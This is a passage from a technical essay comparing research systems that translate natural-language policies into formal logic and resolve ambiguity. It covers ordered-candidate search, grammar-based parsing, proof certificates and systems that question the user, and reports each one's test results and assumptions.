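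| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the ordered formulas | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, one question per formula, no ordering | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Majority vote, which takes the largest group of equivalent formulas, was unsafe in 25% of cases, and letting a model choose the most consistent formula was unsafe in 10%. The largest group was wrong, for example, on a rule that requires all methods of a web interface to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidate formulas required logging for any methods that exist, while three also required at least one method to exist. The smaller group was right, because AWS treats an interface with no logging configured as a violation. The two groups differ only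 on interfaces with no methods, so that is the case to ask the policy's author about.

The test without the ordering used the same model but asked it whether each whole formula guarantees the statement. It was unsafe in five cases, and in six it rejected every candidate, including the right one. In three cases, it accepted a weaker formula while rejecting a stronger one that implies it. Judging the difference between two formulas is evidently easier for the model than judging a complete formula against a sentence, and the same may well be true for people.

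The test covered only 20 cases. Even if they were a random sample, finding no unsafe selections would be compatible with a true rate of about 14%, and the difference between none and two could be due to chance. The test excluded the 44 rules whose candidates all agreed. Like repeated translation, the method cannot detect a wrong reading that every candidate shares.

A larger test used the same 64 rules and two altered versions of each. This gave 152 statements whose candidates disagreed. A model flagged 13 of the selected formulas as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In ten cases, no candidate was strong enough. In the other three, the model had wrongly accepted a step to a weaker formula. Acar and Goldweber count the ten as cases where the system should have declined to answer, which makes 149 of 152 selections safe (98%). But the program returned a formula in all ten,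 and counting those as unsafe leaves 139 safe selections (91%). Nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so there may be more errors.

Two of the three confirmed errors involved the same encryption setting. The rule required the value "ENABLED", but the selected formula also accepted "enabled", which doesn't turn encryption on. The third error involved the note "(Node.js and Python only)" in a rule for programs written directly into a configuration file. The model took the note to mean that the rule applies only to those two languages, but AWS allows such programs only in those languages, so the selected formula accepted a Java configuration that cannot be deployed. The model's reading, which Acar and Goldweber call "textually defensible", is a silent disambiguation by the component that was supposed to guard against it.

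Their central theorem is that if the model never accepts a false step, the selected formula is safe, however poor the candidates are. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the result stricter than it needs to be. A step counts as false if it is false under the intended meaning, so if the model consistently answers for another reading, the theorem guarantees safety for that reading instead. In the main test, a solver could decide 23 of the steps the model had accepted, and 22 were correct.

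### One question about the contractor rule

The contractor rule has only two candidates, and reading 1 is the stronger. The undecided cases are the ones on which the two readings differ, where staff share a record with a contractor who has signed and no manager has approved:

share ∧ s ∧ ¬m

Whether the record is anonymised makes no difference, so the author has one question to answer: if no manager has approved, may staff share a record with a contractor who has signed? "No" selects reading 1 and "yes" selects reading 2.

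In Acar and Goldweber's system, however, the model processes this question before the author sees it. If it interprets the sentence as reading 2, it accepts the extra cases and both searches end at reading 2. If it interprets the sentence as reading 1, both searches end there. Either way, the residue is empty. The author gets the question only if the model detects that the sentence is ambiguous and doesn't choose either reading. In the main test, the solver found the residue empty in 13 of the 20 cases and couldn't decide the other seven because their context was in prose. At least 11 of those 13 selections matched the expert's formula, so the model usually settled the disagreement correctly. Acar and Goldweber have not yet tested putting the remaining questions to anyone.

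The published program can also miss an ambiguity when no reading is stronger than another. It assumes, without checking, that each of the strongest candidates guarantees the statement and that the statement guarantees each of the weakest. If the only candidates are "reset the contractor's password" and "reset the employee's password", each is among both the strongest and the weakest. The residue would then require that IT reset both passwords and neither, which is impossible, so the program would report no ambiguity. The theory includes a check on the starting formulas that could prevent this, but the program omits it. That omission is also why the program returned formulas in the ten cases where it should have declined.

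### When the stricter reading is not safe

Enforcing the stricter reading until the author answers avoids permitting anything the sentence forbids, but a formula can do that simply by forbidding too much. In the larger test, joining all the candidates with "and" produced a formula at least as strict as the system's own selection in all 152 cases.

When a single cloud rule is too strict, an engineer loses some time fixing a configuration that was already fine. Excess strictness does more harm in the two-rule policy, because the second rule requires staff to give any requested record to a contractor who has signed. Suppose the author meant reading 2, and a signed contractor requests a record that no manager has approved for sharing. Staff must then hand it over, but a system that enforces reading 1 blocks the transfer and makes the company break its second rule.

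Enforcing reading 2 is no safer. If the author meant reading 1, the two rules conflict here, and the company breaks one of them whichever reading the system enforces. Waiting for the author's answer also means withholding the record, so the company should ask the author before a contractor makes a request.

The stricter reading is therefore a safe default only where doing nothing is always permitted. Acar and Goldweber note a related limit for agreements that combine assumptions with guarantees: searching for each part separately would be unsound, and a strong guarantee under a weak assumption may be impossible to fulfil.

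### Taking the readings from a grammar

A model may never write a formula for a reading it rarely chooses. A grammar can supply such readings because it lists the structures a sentence allows, regardless of which one the model would choose. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar to translate instructions for robots, such as "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". A robot that drives through A to reach B complies if "while avoiding A" applies only to C, but not if it applies to both destinations. The contractor rule is also unclear about how much its condition covers.

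Their program keeps up to 40 grammatical structures for each sentence, uses fixed templates to turn them into formulas, and merges equivalent formulas. In a test on 12 sentences, it produced one formula for each of the seven unambiguous ones. The other five had 14 readings in total, and the program found them all. When asked to list the readings of the same five sentences, ChatGPT found 11, including both readings of the instruction about B and C. That is far better than the 2023 models did when they weren't asked for a second reading.

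The program's perfect score comes from a narrow test. The researchers chose the sentences, wrote the templates and identified the reference readings. The templates cover little beyond reaching places, avoiding them and meeting time limits, so a policy on customer records would need many more.

The program also gives each formula a plausibility score, which could mislead a user because it reflects the parser's ranking of the readings rather than the user's intent. For an instruction to reach B and then C while avoiding A, the reading in which the robot avoids A for the whole trip scored about 1%, though a user might easily mean that. A tool that hid low-scoring readings to save the user time would hide this one.

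*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large hand-built English grammar to check a formula that a model has written. A program derives the readings the grammar allows, and a solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. If it is, the program issues a certificate. The program rejects the formula if an exhaustive search finds no match, and abstains if it could not complete the search.

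Clark and Katz tested whether a program could catch mistranslations. They paired 2,000 long sentences with formulas and put one deliberate error in half of the formulas. The program certified all 1,000 correct formulas and rejected all 1,000 wrong ones. They also tried small, old language models as judges. The best of these accepted nearly all the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones.

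However, a certificate means only that the formula matches at least one reading. If the grammar could handle the contractor rule, the program would certify either formula. When Clark and Katz checked 3,000 translations by language models, the program certified ten that differed from the reference formula. Five came from sentences of the form "Some A is not B", which the grammar also allows to mean that no A is B. A policy stating that some records are not confidential could therefore get a certificate for a formula under which no record is confidential. Clark and Katz accept that speakers wouldn't ordinarily intend this reading. They regard the other five, which reversed the order of "some" and "every", as legitimate alternatives that the reference had left out.

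The program has often derived the other readings by the time it issues a certificate, so it could list them for the policy author. In one experiment, Clark and Katz instead showed readings to the translating model. They took 500 rejected formulas and gave the model up to three attempts to repair each. Only 4.8% of the formulas received a certificate when the model was just told to try again, compared with 62.6% when it was shown formulas for admissible readings. But a model that copies one of several readings still makes a choice that belongs to the author, and the resulting formula now has a certificate.

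The caution that makes the certificates reliable also limits their use. On one collection of simple rules, the program certified 77.8% of the correct reference formulas and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz also tried answering logic questions only when every sentence involved had a certificate. All the answers were right, but they covered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the collection. Policies are much less regular than these collections. The program's logic also has no equality or arithmetic, so it could not express that the low-season fee is 75% of the regular one.

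### How well people answer

In nl2spec, a tool that Cosler and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model matches parts of a sentence with parts of a temporal logic formula, and the user can edit the matches. If the model matched "a manager approves and the record is anonymised" with m ∧ a, an attentive user could notice the grouping of reading 2. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models and Model Checkers* (2024), Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, who also worked on nl2spec, name ambiguity and the need to validate translations as the two challenges for such systems.

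Showing someone a formula helps only if they read it correctly. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* takes an example from Greenman and colleagues' research on how people misunderstand temporal logic. "The red light is on until the blue light comes on" leaves open whether the red light then goes off. In temporal logic, "until" doesn't require it to. A user who assumes it does could approve a formula that allows both lights to stay on.

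Asking the user about a concrete case avoids this problem. The same paper presents Monty, a system that formalizes statements about what a Java program should do. A model proposes formulas, and automatic tests show which of them the program satisfies. Monty keeps the best-scoring formula that the program satisfies and the best-scoring one that it violates. It then finds a case on which the two formulas disagree and asks the user whether that case fits what they meant. This is a form of learning from labelled cases, in which the user's answer is the label.

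The researchers simulated the user by answering from the known correct formula, so their test doesn't show how well people would answer. The question also rarely mattered, because only nine of the 416 tasks in the main collection reached it with a correct formula among the two. Monty chose the correct formula in all nine with one model and in seven with another.

Monty would also miss some ambiguities, because it never shows the user two readings together if the program satisfies both. For the contractor rule, a log of past transfers could replace the program. If every transfer in the log had a manager's approval and one of the two safeguards, both readings would fit the log, and Monty would drop one without letting the user choose.

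Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran tests with human participants in *Choose, Don't Label*. Their system, Socrates, identifies which of many candidate programs a user wants. In one example, a user wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, but the edited photo she supplies also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. Socrates describes an imaginary photo on which the candidates disagree and asks which people should stay unblurred. It offers a few answers, grouped so that choosing any one rules out a large share of the candidates.

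Eighteen computer science students answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates and questions from older systems that ask for the correct output for a given input. They got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of the output questions right, taking a little under a minute per question for both kinds. The lower figure doesn't show that policy authors would misjudge the case of the signed contractor, because that question needs only a "yes" or "no", while producing an output could involve typing a whole table or finding every relevant object in a photo. The students were also working from someone else's description of a task. Policy authors should know their own intentions better, though they may be less used to thinking about unusual cases.

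The chance of at least one wrong answer grows with the number of questions. With simulated users who always answered correctly, Socrates needed four to six questions on average and found the right program in all 157 tasks. If people answer each question correctly 88.5% of the time and their errors are independent, they will answer four in a row correctly about 61% of the time.

Asking fewer questions makes each one harder. Ten yes-or-no questions can single out one of 1,024 policies. Five questions with four answers each can do the same, but each must combine two ambiguities that may be unrelated. Barnaby and colleagues found a similar trade-off when Socrates used any situation that separated two candidates instead of searching for the most informative one. The situations it described were simpler, but it needed twice as many questions. The researchers kept sessions under 45 minutes to limit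 fatigue but did not measure how many questions people would tolerate. An author with hundreds of rules might reach that limit quickly.

### What each method still assumes

| Method | What it can give the author | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered candidates (Acar and Goldweber) | A formula for the undecided cases | The model proposes every relevant reading and doesn't choose between them when it answers the search's questions |
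| Several parses (Fushimi and colleagues) | A scored list of formulas | The ambiguity is grammatical, and the grammar and templates cover the sentence |
| Certificate (Clark and Katz) | Proof that a formula matches one reading | Any reading the grammar allows is acceptable |
| Labelled case (Monty) | One case to judge | The intended formula is one of the two that Monty keeps, and the user judges the case correctly |
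| Multiple choice (Barnaby and colleagues) | A short series of questions | The intended program is among the candidates, and every answer is correct |

None of these tests involved a policy author, and an author may not have any of the listed readings in mind. If asked about the signed contractor without a manager's approval, the author might reply that sharing is fine as long as the record is anonymised. Reading 1 forbids that case, and reading 2 would also allow sharing the record with the customer's name on it. The author's reply, combined with the cases that both readings permit, gives a third rule, under which any two of the three conditions are enough. A yes-or-no question would push this author into a policy they don't want. Choosing an option such as "none of the above", which Socrates offers in its example, would show that the sentence needs rewriting.
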